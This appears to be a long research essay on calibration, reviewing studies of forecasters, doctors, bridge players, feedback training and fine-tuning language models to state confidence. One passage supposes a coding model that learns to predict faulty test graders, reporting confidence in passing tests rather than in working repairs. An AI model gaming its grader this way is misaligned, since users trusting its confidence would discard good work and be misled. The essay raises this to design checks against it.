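Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when to trust an expert's intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitions are flawed, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders whose intuitions were good. They expected to disagree but settled on two conditions. The environment must contain valid cues, which are signs that go with particular outcomes, and the expert must have had enough opportunity to learn them. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, and an experienced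 commander has seen many fires. A stock trader has fewer such cues, because the price already reflects any useful public information. The outcomes need not be certain. Poker meets the first condition because a good player can learn to recognise favourable bets, even though she will lose many of them.

Kahneman and Klein advise judging an intuition by these conditions rather than by how sure the expert feels, because correct and mistaken intuitions can feel the same.

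These are conditions for accuracy, which is different from calibration. If nothing predicts an outcome, an expert cannot have any resolution, but she can still be perfectly calibrated by giving the base rate every time. An unpredictable environment therefore makes experts overconfident only if they fail to notice how unpredictable it is, and poor feedback does the most harm by keeping them from noticing.

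### Forecasting rain

The US National Weather Service has included probabilities in its rain forecasts nationwide since 1965. A 30% forecast means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inches will fall at any given point in the area during a 12-hour period. The official rain gauge shows soon afterwards whether that much fell, and the forecaster makes the same kind of judgment on the next shift.

Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from the service's records and from experiments that forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. Since a forecaster who only repeated the base rate would be calibrated too, meteorologists also calculate a skill score, which shows how much better the forecasts are than that:

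skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score from always giving the base rate)

Skill, in the terms of Murphy's formula for the Brier score, is resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty. The coding agent in the first section, which said 90% or 60%, had a skill of only 5%. Bickel and Kim's *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* reports a skill of about 31% for Murphy and Winkler's sample of Weather Service forecasts. Forecasters could not have achieved this by repeating a stable base rate.

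Bickel and Kim collected about 169,000 forecasts for 42 places in the United States from The Weather Channel's website between 2004 and 2006. Same-day forecasts had a skill of 36%. Those that gave a 40% to 90% chance of rain were well calibrated, but those that gave a lower chance overstated it.

### Bridge players

In bridge, a pair of players bids for a contract, which commits them to winning a certain number of tricks. To bid well, they have to judge their chance of making the contract, and they find out within minutes whether they did.

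Gideon Keren (1987) asked bridge players in real tournaments to estimate the chance that the final contract would succeed. The experts were almost perfectly calibrated, while the amateurs were overconfident. The amateurs also saw the result of every hand, so prompt and accurate feedback is evidently not enough to produce good calibration. Perhaps the amateurs hadn't played enough, or hadn't learned which features of a hand matter. It is also possible that people who judge contracts badly rarely become experts, in which case selection explains part of the difference.

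*Unskilled and optimistic* (2013) reports on competitive bridge players who predicted their results before each session and received feedback after it. Their predictions were overconfident even though they knew how good they were relative to other players and had an unbiased memory of their past results.

Keren's experts judged a single contract after seeing their cards and hearing the bidding. The players in the later study predicted how a whole session would go before it began. They remembered the relevant record correctly but apparently did not rely on it enough, like Buehler and colleagues' students, who recalled their past assignments and still predicted that they would finish early. The session predictions are also closer to self-assessment than rain forecasts are.

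### Coughs and political forecasts

Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (1981) asked physicians at a clinic to estimate the probability of pneumonia in patients who came in with a cough. The estimates were far too high when compared with chest X-rays.

A clinic is a poor place to learn how likely a patient with a cough is to have pneumonia. Most coughs clear up whatever the doctor does, so recovery after antibiotics can seem to confirm a wrong diagnosis. Doctors also don't normally X-ray patients they think are well. But poor feedback may not explain all the errors. Missing a case of pneumonia is worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, so a cautious doctor may raise her estimate. A forecaster has less reason to raise the probability in a routine forecast.

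Political experts have to wait much longer for feedback. Philip Tetlock (2005) spent many years collecting experts' predictions about political and economic events and found that the experts were overconfident. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his results, the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that the task is impossible because history on this scale is too complex to predict.

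The evidence doesn't quite support such a strong conclusion. If the experts did no better than newspaper readers, their experience had not taught them anything useful for this task. There may have been nothing to learn, or they may rarely have received clear feedback. Someone who makes ten-year forecasts can check only a few in a career, and may be able to argue that a failed one was nearly right. Studying shorter forecasts with clear outcomes would help separate the two explanations. Neither explanation excuses the overconfidence, since experts facing an impossible task could have given probabilities close to the base rate.

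### When only some outcomes are visible

Quick, accurate feedback can still mislead when it covers only some of the cases. Einhorn and Hogarth (1978) described how this happens to an employer who sees how her hires turn out but never finds out about the people she rejected.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for 200 jobs, and 600 of them would do well. An employer who can't tell them apart will hire 120 good workers and 80 poor ones. A skilled employer might hire 160 good workers. If the unskilled employer trains everyone she hires, and the training turns half of the poor workers into good ones, she will also end up with 160.

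| | Hired people who do well | Rejected people who would have done well |
|---|---|---|
| No skill | 120 of 200 (60%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |
| Skill | 160 of 200 (80%) | 440 of 800 (55%) |
| No skill, but training after hiring | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) |

The employer can see only the middle column. If she has no skill but trains her staff, her record looks the same as a skilled employer's. She could even be well calibrated on the people she hires, if she is 80% sure that each one will succeed. But if she is also 80% sure that each person she rejects would have failed, she is right about only 40% of them, and she can't learn this because she never sees how they would have done. To find out, she would have to hire some people she would normally reject.

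With the training, as with the physician's unwashed hands, the judge's own actions help make the prediction come true. A doctor who gives antibiotics to everyone she diagnoses with pneumonia faces both problems, since she doesn't follow up the people she sent home and can't tell which of the patients she treated would have recovered anyway.

People can fail to learn even when feedback isn't selective. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school sent back statistics showing that the assessments had almost no value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate and could predict how the candidate would do. Overall results may be hard to apply to an individual, which is one reason the form of feedback matters as well as whether people get it.

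A company that uses a coding agent can easily create the employer's problem. If it installs only the repairs that the agent rates at least 80% likely to work, it will learn how often those repairs work, but not how many of the discarded ones would have worked. It could estimate that number by testing a random sample of the discarded repairs.

### Why else might rain forecasters be well calibrated?

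Rain forecasters get good feedback, but they also have other advantages over doctors and political experts, any of which could explain some of their success.

Weather forecasters may be well calibrated partly because computers help them. Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, note that Weather Service offices routinely received probabilities calculated by statistical methods. If those probabilities were well calibrated, a forecaster could be too, just by copying them. If that explains forecasters' calibration, the lesson for other professions would be to give experts good statistical estimates, and feedback would matter less.

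The Weather Channel's forecasts offer a rough test, because its human forecasters rarely changed the computer's output when forecasting more than six days ahead. The correlation in this selection from Bickel and Kim's results is between the stated probability of rain and whether it rained.

| Days ahead | Brier score | Correlation | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.095 | 0.62 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.140 | 0.42 | 16% |
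| 6 | 0.158 | 0.24 | 5% |
| 7 | 0.167 | 0.18 | 0% |
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.18 | −12% |
| 9 | 0.179 | 0.16 | −8% |

Bickel and Kim infer that the human forecasters added considerable skill, since forecasts for up to six days ahead were so much better than the longer-range ones. Most of the decline could reflect the difficulty of forecasting further ahead, but that alone should reduce skill to zero at worst. The forecasts for eight days ahead had the same correlation with rain as those for seven days, so they contained about as much information, but they did much worse because the probabilities were too extreme. The computer's most common forecast for eight days ahead was a 60% chance of rain. Nine days ahead, the actual frequency of rain stayed between 12% and 32% regardless of the forecast.

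So a computer's probabilities are not automatically well calibrated, and someone who copied these probabilities would have done worse than someone who always gave the base rate. This does not show that human forecasters would do well without computers. Novak, Bailey and colleagues found in *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* that human forecasters also improved on the raw output of weather models, but the forecasters could see that output, and the study measured accuracy, not calibration.

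#### One gauge or twenty

Rain forecasters also answer the same question repeatedly, while doctors see many different complaints and political experts constantly face new situations. An experiment in St. Louis allows a fairer comparison than one between professions, because the same forecasters answered a familiar question and an unfamiliar one about the same rain.

In *Point and Area Precipitation Probability Forecasts*, Winkler and Murphy (1975) had 14 Weather Service forecasters make 771 sets of forecasts between November 1972 and March 1973. The forecasters gave the usual probability of rain at a point, averaged over the area, and the probability of rain somewhere in the area, meaning at one or more of 20 rain gauges.

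The familiar forecasts were accurate and well calibrated, but the unfamiliar ones were considerably too low on average. They also often made little sense, since the chance of rain somewhere in the area must be at least as high as the chance at any one point. In their first report on the experiment, *Subjective Probability Forecasting Experiments in Meteorology*, Murphy and Winkler (1973) found that forecasters gave the area a lower probability than one of its points on 8% of occasions. On another 89%, they gave it the same probability as the point where they thought rain was most likely, which is correct only if any rain in the area is certain to reach that point.

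These forecasters had years of practice with probabilities, the same weather data for both questions and no obvious motive to exaggerate one of them, but their good calibration on one question did not carry over to the other, closely related one. This may be because they lacked feedback. Outside the experiment, the service usually measured rain at only one gauge in each area, so forecasters never found out how often it rained elsewhere nearby.

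Another possible reason is confusion about the question. Winkler and Murphy cite a survey of almost 700 forecasters in which only 40% preferred the official definition of a rain probability, while 36% preferred "the chance of rain somewhere in the area". But the St. Louis forecasters had careful definitions printed on every response sheet, so they should at least have known that the two questions were different.

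The result fits what Kahneman and Klein call fractionated expertise, in which professionals are skilled at some parts of their job but not others. The two think this is the rule. Weather forecasters are better at routine forecasts of rain and temperature than at forecasts of hail, and auditors may judge accounts receivable well but do much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* describes a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions. The St. Louis experiment suggests that those conditions can hold for a single question without holding for a whole profession.

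The rain forecasters' record therefore supports only the claim that people can give well-calibrated probabilities for a question they answer repeatedly, with good information and prompt results. People often use it to support broader claims. No comparison here isolates how much of the forecasters' success comes from feedback.

### When the tests are wrong

A coding model in training appears to have an even kinder environment than a rain forecaster does. Within minutes, automatic tests can check every repair it attempts, including those where its confidence was lowest. The model can also attempt the same task many times, whereas a forecaster sees each day's weather only once.

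But unlike rain gauges, automatic tests are often wrong. They can reject a good repair, for example by requiring a particular function name that wasn't in the task description. They can also pass a bad repair because they don't check the broken part.

OpenAI examined this problem in two of the most widely used sets of software repair tasks. In February 2026 it published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the set on which Barkan and colleagues had tested agents' confidence. The audit covered 138 of the 500 tasks and found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. Models often failed these 138 tasks, so the flawed share of the whole set is probably much lower, but it is at least 16%. In July 2026 OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro were broken.

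Kaddour and colleagues used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to show that models were badly overconfident about coding agents' work. Suppose faulty tests made 30 of those tasks impossible to pass even with a correct repair. The agents' success rates on the remaining 70 would be 50% for GPT, 31% for Gemini and 39% for Claude. After seeing the patches, the assessors gave average estimates of 73%, 77% and 61%. If they were about as confident on the sound tasks as on the broken ones, they would still have been overconfident by at least 20 percentage points, so faulty tests could explain some of the gap but are unlikely to explain all of it.

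#### Learning to predict the grader

Faulty tests do more harm when developers use them to train a model's confidence. Suppose the reward is based on the Brier score, and the outcome is 1 if the repair passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The model then gets the best average reward by stating the probability that the tests will pass. This differs from the probability that the repair works:

chance of passing = (chance it works × share of good repairs that pass) + (chance it doesn't × share of bad repairs that pass)

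If the tests pass 80% of good repairs and 10% of bad ones, the best reports are these:

| Chance that the repair works | Confidence that earns the best reward |
|---|---|
| 90% | 73% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 30% | 31% |
| 10% | 17% |

A model that learned these numbers would look perfectly calibrated when checked against the same tests, but users would find it underconfident about its best repairs and overconfident about its worst. If the tests made mistakes equally often on every kind of repair, developers could correct this by relabelling the numbers, so that 73% became 90%.

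Relabelling won't work if the model learns which tasks have faulty tests. Suppose a model's repairs work 90% of the time, but on 30% of tasks the tests reject every correct repair. If the model could recognise those tasks, it would get the best reward by reporting confidence close to 0% for their repairs and 90% for the others. Its AUROC would be excellent when measured against the tests. But a user who relied on its confidence scores would throw away about 30% of its repairs, even though most of those repairs work.

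The dark-mode task in Kaddour and colleagues' study shows how hard it can be to tell the two kinds of knowledge apart. Before the attempt, the assessor warned that the agent might not know the exact name of a setting. This warning is a doubt about the repair if the software needs that name, but a prediction about the grader if only the tests require it.

An agent that writes its own tests is more like the physician who carried typhoid on his hands. If it misunderstands what the software should do, it can put the same mistake into both the repair and the tests, and the repair will pass. More tests of the same kind would make the agent more confident without revealing the mistake.

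Even a perfect test suite may judge a repair by a different standard from the one users care about. When it does, training on tests is wicked in the sense that the setting where the model learns doesn't match the setting where people rely on it. The St. Louis forecasters illustrate the risk, since they were well calibrated about rain at a point but gave probabilities that were too low for rain in the surrounding area.

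Familiar tasks create a similar problem. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. A model may be right to be confident about a repair it has seen before, but its calibration on such tasks is a poor guide to how it will do on new software. The models Yax and colleagues studied likewise predicted their own accuracy best on questions close to their training data.

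Developers can check for these problems by having engineers review a random sample of repairs without seeing the model's confidence or the test results. The sample has to include repairs that failed the tests, since reviewing only those that passed would repeat the employer's mistake. Developers could also ask the model related questions about the same work, as Winkler and Murphy did. For instance, if a model gives one repair a 30% chance of failing, it should give at least a 30% chance that a batch containing that repair will have a failure.

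## What different kinds of feedback change

Kahneman had accurate statistics about his officer candidates but learned nothing from them, so good feedback can fail if it comes in a form people cannot use. Outcome feedback is information about whether each judgment was right. Calibration feedback is a person's hit rate at each level of confidence over many judgments. Environmental feedback is information about the task itself, such as which symptoms go with pneumonia.

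A developer could give a coding agent all three kinds of feedback by telling it that yesterday's repair failed, that the repairs it was 90% confident in have worked 70% of the time, and that changes to a certain library often break older programs. The hit rate shows that 90% is too high, but not which of those repairs will fail. Knowing about the library helps the agent pick out the likely failures without showing it how confident to be. So calibration feedback should improve calibration and environmental feedback resolution, and experiments on people mostly support this.

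### Showing people their hit rates

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 probability judgments each. According to Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, each session ended with a personal calibration graph and several scores, which an experimenter discussed with the volunteer for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions had the same result. The training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the volunteers seemed to need no training, since they already used probabilities quite well on some tasks.

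In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters* (Benson and Önkal, 1992), people forecast the results of 55 football games in each of four sessions and received feedback before each of the last three. Those who saw their hit rates became better calibrated, and their average probability fell. The improvement came in one step, between the second and third sessions, after two rounds of feedback. Simple outcome feedback did very little. Feedback about resolution was hardly more useful, perhaps because a poor resolution score doesn't show a forecaster how to tell likely winners from likely losers.

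### Teaching people about the task

Stone and Opel compared calibration feedback and environmental feedback on the same task. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each work came from the later of two periods, such as medieval and Renaissance. After 100 slides, one group received personal calibration graphs and a few minutes of advice, mainly about avoiding extreme probabilities. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on how to recognise each period. A third received no training. Everyone then judged 100 new slides. Half the slides were hard and half were easy, based on how another group of students had done on them.

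| Before → after | Calibration graph | Art lecture | No training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard slides: correct | 56% → 58% | 57% → 71% | 58% → 60% |
| Hard slides: overconfidence (points) | 19 → 11 | 18 → 18 | 19 → 17 |
| Hard slides: resolution | 0.048 → 0.039 | 0.054 → 0.092 | 0.055 → 0.056 |
| Easy slides: correct | 73% → 75% | 74% → 81% | 75% → 79% |
| Easy slides: overconfidence (points) | 4 → −2 | 4 → 11 | 5 → 2 |
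| Easy slides: resolution | 0.106 → 0.116 | 0.109 → 0.141 | 0.112 → 0.135 |

The calibration graph reduced overconfidence without improving resolution. The lecture improved accuracy and resolution, but on easy slides it raised average confidence from 78% to 92%, much more than it raised accuracy. The students knew they had learned something but had no way to tell how much, and Stone and Opel consider their mistake reasonable.

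Some of these effects are uncertain because the untrained group changed too. Compared with that group, the graph's effect on overconfidence was barely significant on hard slides (p = 0.05) and not significant on easy ones. The lecture improved resolution significantly more than no training, but only on hard slides.

Resolution also has a slightly different meaning in this experiment, because it measures how well people separated later works from earlier ones. Suppose a well-calibrated student says either 75% or 25% for every slide. She separates the periods fairly well, but she is always 75% confident in her answer, so she can't use her confidence to decide which answers to check. The lecture clearly made students better at dating art, but it is less clear that it made them better at noticing their own mistakes.

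### Learning from one result at a time

Outcome feedback can correct one kind of error while adding another. In *Outcome feedback reduces over-forecasting of inflation and overconfidence in forecasts* (Niu and Harvey, 2022), people saw ten years of inflation figures for each of 20 unnamed countries and forecast the next year's figure. They also gave the probability that each forecast would fall within 20% of the true figure. One group saw the true figure after each forecast for only the first ten countries, and the other group never saw it. The table gives averages over all 20 countries for the 87 people in the analysis, in percentage points.

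| | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate of inflation | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Random scatter in forecasts | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Average size of error | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Overconfidence | 24 | 33 |

People who received feedback overestimated inflation less, but their forecasts were more erratic, so the average error was the same. Niu and Harvey suspect that seeing the results made inflation look more volatile, and that people imitated this in their forecasts. Feedback also reduced overconfidence, mainly by stopping it from growing. People who never saw a result became more confident in the second half, though their forecasts had not improved.

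The benefits lasted after the feedback stopped, which suggests that people had learned something rather than just tried harder. In a second experiment, people learned as much from seeing a result after every fifth forecast as after every forecast. This resembles the sudden improvement from calibration feedback. One or two results may be enough to show someone that her forecasts are too high.

Niu and Harvey's review of earlier experiments suggests that outcome feedback can reduce bias in confidence when the questions are related, such as which of two causes of death is more common, but has generally not helped with unrelated trivia. A theoretical argument in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) may help explain why. Someone who never learns the results can expect to be well calibrated only if she regards the questions as independent. If one mistaken belief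 affects many answers, such as a belief that inflation usually rises, those answers will tend to be wrong together, and a few results can reveal the mistake. With unrelated trivia, she would have to keep count of many results to discover that she is generally too confident.

Learning their results can also mislead people about how well they are doing overall. Stone and Opel describe an experiment by Arkes and colleagues in which people answered five practice questions that looked easy but were hard. Those who learned their results became slightly underconfident on the next 30 questions. In another experiment, on vocabulary, outcome feedback increased overconfidence, presumably because people thought they were doing better than they were. Stone and Opel conclude that outcome feedback makes confidence more accurate to the extent that it shows people how well they are doing overall.

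### Do people only learn to lower their numbers?

A person can become better calibrated without getting any better at judging her answers. Fischhoff, MacGregor and Lichtenstein (1983), in *Categorical Confidence*, worried that people who see their hit rates simply lower all their probabilities. Suppose someone is 80% confident on hard questions and gets 60% right. She learns to subtract 20 points, which makes her well calibrated on similar questions. On an easier test where she gets 85% right, she would once have said 85%, but now she says 65% and is badly underconfident.

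Stone and Opel's students behaved somewhat like this. After seeing their calibration graphs, they mostly gave probabilities between 30% and 70%, while the most common answers in the other groups were 0% and 100%. Their average confidence fell by about six points on the hard slides and four on the easy ones, but to be well calibrated they needed to lower it much more on the hard slides and hardly at all on the easy ones. Similarly, Niu and Harvey found that feedback lowered overconfidence by about the same amount on easy and hard forecasts. Benson and Önkal's forecasters also changed how they used the scale, switching from two-digit probabilities to rounder ones.

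The best evidence comes from a later test of the volunteers in the 1980 training study. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave 15 of them 500 new or long-forgotten questions, three months to a year after their training. They also tested 12 untrained people and eight people, including themselves, who knew the research on overconfidence. Most questions asked which of two places had more people. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff called a question easy if the two populations were far apart, which avoided the artefact that arises when researchers use the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence.

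| | Untrained | Trained | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 6 | −3 | −7 |
| Miscalibration | 0.012 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Sensitivity to difficulty | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is the rise in average confidence from hard questions to easy ones, divided by the rise in accuracy, so it would be 1 if both rose equally. The trained volunteers were better calibrated than the untrained people but no more sensitive to difficulty. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff admitted that the volunteers may have been lucky to get a test about as hard as their training. From the results on easy and hard questions, they estimated that the volunteers would be best calibrated on a test where they got 63% right, close to their actual score.

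All eight researchers became underconfident, apparently because they tried too hard to avoid overconfidence. They were more sensitive to difficulty than the other groups, but the reason is unclear because they also knew more of the answers and had much more experience of thinking about probabilities.

Fischhoff and colleagues tested whether people give poor probabilities because they pay too little attention to how sure they feel. They had 175 people sort 50 questions into piles by confidence before giving each pile a probability. These people were still overconfident by 11 to 14 points, about as much as people who had rated the same questions one at a time. Careful sorting can't show people how often they are right when they feel 80% sure, because it gives them no feedback on their answers.

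Lowering probabilities is still useful when they are too high. It could also explain some of the modest transfer in the 1980 training study, because people who have learned to give lower probabilities will do better on any task where they used to be overconfident.

### Can people improve their resolution?

The strongest claim that feedback can strengthen the association between confidence and performance comes from Carpenter and colleagues, in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training* (2019). Two groups practised a visual task over eight sessions. One group received feedback on how well its confidence ratings matched its performance, and the other only on its performance. The two groups did about equally well at the task, but in the first group confidence became more closely associated with performance. (Carpenter and colleagues call this association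 metacognitive calibration, though it is closer to what other researchers call resolution.) The improvement carried over to an untrained type of image and to a memory test. *A Bayesian Inference Model for Metamemory*, which reanalyses the memory data, describes memory tests with words and abstract shapes.

Rouy and colleagues (2022) argued that two flaws in the experiment could have produced the improvement. Participants were not paid for their ratings in the first session, and the instructions for the confidence scale did not match the payments. Rouy and colleagues corrected both flaws in a new experiment and found moderate evidence that the training had no effect. Haddara and Rahnev (2022) tested outcome feedback on 518 people doing visual tasks. The feedback improved calibration but not resolution, even after seven days of training. This result is less directly relevant to Carpenter and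 colleagues' claim because the participants in Carpenter's study received feedback on their confidence ratings.

Feedback may sometimes do more than improve calibration. In *Effects of feedback on probabilistic forecasts of stock prices*, Önkal and Muradoğlu (1995) found that calibration improved in all three feedback groups. They also found better forecasting skill among people who received calibration information with an overall score, and among those who saw outcomes laid out in the same format as their forecasts. But skill scores usually combine calibration and resolution, so better skill doesn't necessarily mean better resolution.

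People may have a general ability to judge their own answers, which training could target. According to *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, people who judge their answers efficiently on one kind of task tend to do so on others, though part of the ability is specific to each task. This makes it plausible that training on one task would help on others, but it doesn't show that training works. For now, there is good evidence that feedback can improve people's calibration, but it is doubtful that feedback on confidence improves their resolution.

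### Training a model to state its confidence

After a model is trained, developers can rescale its stated confidence, for example by replacing every 90% with 70%, but this improves only calibration. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further, could in principle improve resolution too.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. They built the training examples in three steps:

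1. They asked the model each question ten times and recorded its most common answer and how often it gave that answer.
2. They found how often the most common answer was right at each level of agreement. On one set of academic questions, for example, answers that appeared eight times in ten might be right only 35% of the time.
3. They trained the model to give its most common answer along with that hit rate as its confidence, plus or minus a small random amount.

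After GPT-4.1-mini was trained on academic questions, arithmetic problems and trivia, its confidence estimates improved on new questions of the same kinds. On arithmetic, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77, and expected calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.06. Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC did not come from better answers.

When the researchers left out the second step, the model learned to report how often its answers agreed. AUROC was about the same, but calibration error was 0.23 to 0.40, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 with the hit rates. The hit rates therefore improved calibration, much as rescaling would have, while learning to report agreement improved resolution.

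So fine-tuning did more than relabel the model's confidence ratings, but it may not have given the model any new information about itself. Agreement among the model's answers was already a sign of accuracy. Before training, its stated confidence mostly stayed close to 90%, which conveyed little of this information. After training, it could convey more of it in a single attempt. People may gain less from such training if their confidence ratings already express most of what they can sense about their answers.

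#### New subjects and a new question

Steyvers and colleagues also trained models to compare two questions and choose the one they were more likely to answer correctly. They then tested every version on three subjects that the training had not covered. The table gives AUROC followed by expected calibration error for GPT-4.1-mini's confidence in single answers.

| New subject | Before training | Trained to rate answers | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
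|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.18 | 0.63 / 0.13 | 0.76 / 0.13 |
| Medicine | 0.71 / 0.23 | 0.75 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.27 | 0.79 / 0.15 |
| Law | 0.58 / 0.33 | 0.63 / 0.20 | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.66 / 0.15 |

Training to rate answers improved resolution on all three new subjects, though by less than on familiar ones. Calibration improved in medicine and law but got worse on common misconceptions. The training sets had an unusually large share of questions to which the model gave conflicting answers, and these tend to be hard. The model may therefore have become too cautious for an easier test, as Fischhoff and colleagues feared people would, but calibration error doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

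Learning to compare questions did not make the model better at rating its answers, and learning to rate answers did not reliably help it compare questions. This is surprising because a model with a good sense of which answers are right should be able to use it for both tasks. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. The timing may also matter, since the model rated an answer after giving it but compared two questions before answering either.

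Training on both tasks gave GPT-4.1-mini the best resolution on all three new subjects and helped it compare questions. Llama's ratings also improved, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. A developer who wants a coding agent to choose which of two repairs to check first should therefore test that choice directly, or have the agent rate both repairs and compare the numbers.

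### Can training average single outcomes?

Benson and Önkal's forecasters learned very little from single outcomes. A model in reinforcement learning usually receives single outcomes too, but it may not need calibration feedback, because its training can average the outcomes automatically.

Suppose developers train an agent's confidence directly to reduce its Brier score, and the agent says 90% for repairs that work 70% of the time. Each success pushes its confidence up in proportion to the error of 0.1, and each failure pushes it down in proportion to the error of 0.9. Over ten typical repairs, the seven successes give a total upward push of 0.7 and the three failures a downward push of 2.7, so confidence falls. At 70%, the pushes are 2.1 in each direction and cancel out. More generally:

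average push = constant × (hit rate − stated confidence)

The pressure to change confidence disappears when confidence equals the hit rate. This doesn't require a calibration graph or an agent that remembers its earlier repairs. In reinforcement learning, a reward based on the Brier score makes the process noisier, but the hit rate is still the best confidence to report.

Training on single outcomes could also teach the agent more than a calibration graph would. Suppose half of the repairs it gives 90% confidence involve familiar software and work 90% of the time, while the other half involve unfamiliar software and work 50% of the time. The graph shows only the overall hit rate of 70%. Training links each outcome to a particular repair, so it can move the agent's confidence towards 90% for familiar software and 50% for unfamiliar software, provided that the agent's internal activity distinguishes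 the two. If it doesn't, confidence will settle at 70% for both, which is well calibrated but has no resolution.

Steyvers and colleagues' results don't directly support this argument, because the researchers calculated the hit rates before training and so, in effect, gave the model calibration feedback. Yax and colleagues' models didn't learn from single outcomes either, since their training target was the probability the model gave to the correct option. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, one with single outcomes and one with hit rates, and compare their calibration and resolution on new questions.

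Even if the averaging works perfectly, it applies only to the mix of tasks in training and the agent's ability at the time. A later update that makes the agent better at repairs could change its confidence by a different amount than its success rate, just as the art lecture made students more accurate but also more overconfident. Developers would then need new outcomes to check whether the agent still succeeds 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

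## Calibration training for forecasters, analysts and doctors

Laboratory training in calibration has mostly used quizzes and lasted a few hours, and researchers rarely checked what people remembered months later. Larger programmes have since trained people who forecast world events, analyse intelligence or diagnose patients. These programmes are a better test of whether training works in practice, but most combined several methods, such as instruction, practice, feedback and teamwork, so it is often hard to tell which one helped.

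### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, started a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events. One of them, the Good Judgment Project, was so far ahead after two years that IARPA stopped funding the other four. The project's members included Philip Tetlock, whose earlier study had found political experts overconfident.

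The project recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs. IARPA supplied the questions, such as whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Volunteers chose which questions to answer and could change their probabilities as often as they liked until a question closed. The researchers gave each day's forecast a Brier score and updated a leaderboard of the volunteers whenever a question closed.

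*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of these forecasts, made by 2,860 people on 344 questions over three years. The project had randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams of about 15, and to receive training or not. Team members shared information and criticised each other's reasoning, but each made their own forecasts.

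Forecasters took about an hour of online training before their first forecast. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened (the outside view), average several opinions, use statistical models where they could, and beware of both overconfidence and excessive caution. They also took a quiz, rated their confidence in their answers, and then learned how accurate they had been.

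For each forecast, Moore and colleagues took the outcome that the person thought most likely and treated its probability as the person's confidence.

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 64.9% | 60.7% | 4.3 |
| Alone, training | 63.5% | 61.5% | 2.0 |
| Team, no training | 65.8% | 62.9% | 2.8 |
| Team, training | 64.3% | 63.6% | 0.7 |

Overall, people were 65.4% confident and 63.3% accurate, so they were overconfident by 2.1 points, though the paper's abstract gives 3%. Training more than halved overconfidence among people who worked alone. About two thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence and the rest from better accuracy. Working in teams mainly improved accuracy. It also seemed to reduce overconfidence, but untrained teams did not differ significantly in overconfidence from untrained people working alone.

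The forecasters were least reliable when they felt certain. They rated an outcome 100% likely in 7.8% of forecasts, and those outcomes happened 84% of the time. Outcomes they rated 95% likely happened 90% of the time. Many of the worst misses were extreme forecasts made soon after a question opened.

Moore and colleagues compare their volunteer forecasters with weather forecasters, who are famously well calibrated. In the last week before a question closed, the volunteers' average Brier score was 0.14, close to the 0.13 that weather forecasters scored for the next day's rain. This comparison isn't very informative, and is weaker evidence than the calibration results, because the answers to many political questions may be fairly clear by the final week, which makes a low score easier to get.

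### How long the training helped, and why

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) measured the effect of training on accuracy over all four years of the tournament in *Developing expert political judgment*. They used the original Brier score, which runs from 0 to 2, so their scores on yes-or-no questions are twice those from the version used so far.

| Year | Brier score without training | Brier score with training | Improvement |
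|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The benefit of the hour-long course lasted through each forecasting season, about nine months. But the project revised the course every year, so these results are more like four tests of similar courses than evidence that the benefit of one lesson lasted four years.

In the first year only, the project also offered a second course, which taught people to question their assumptions and imagine best and worst cases. It improved accuracy by 11%, about as much as the probability course, but Moore and colleagues report that it had no effect on calibration. So the better calibration probably came from something in the probability course, and not simply from spending an hour on training. Neither paper's results can show which part of that course mattered.

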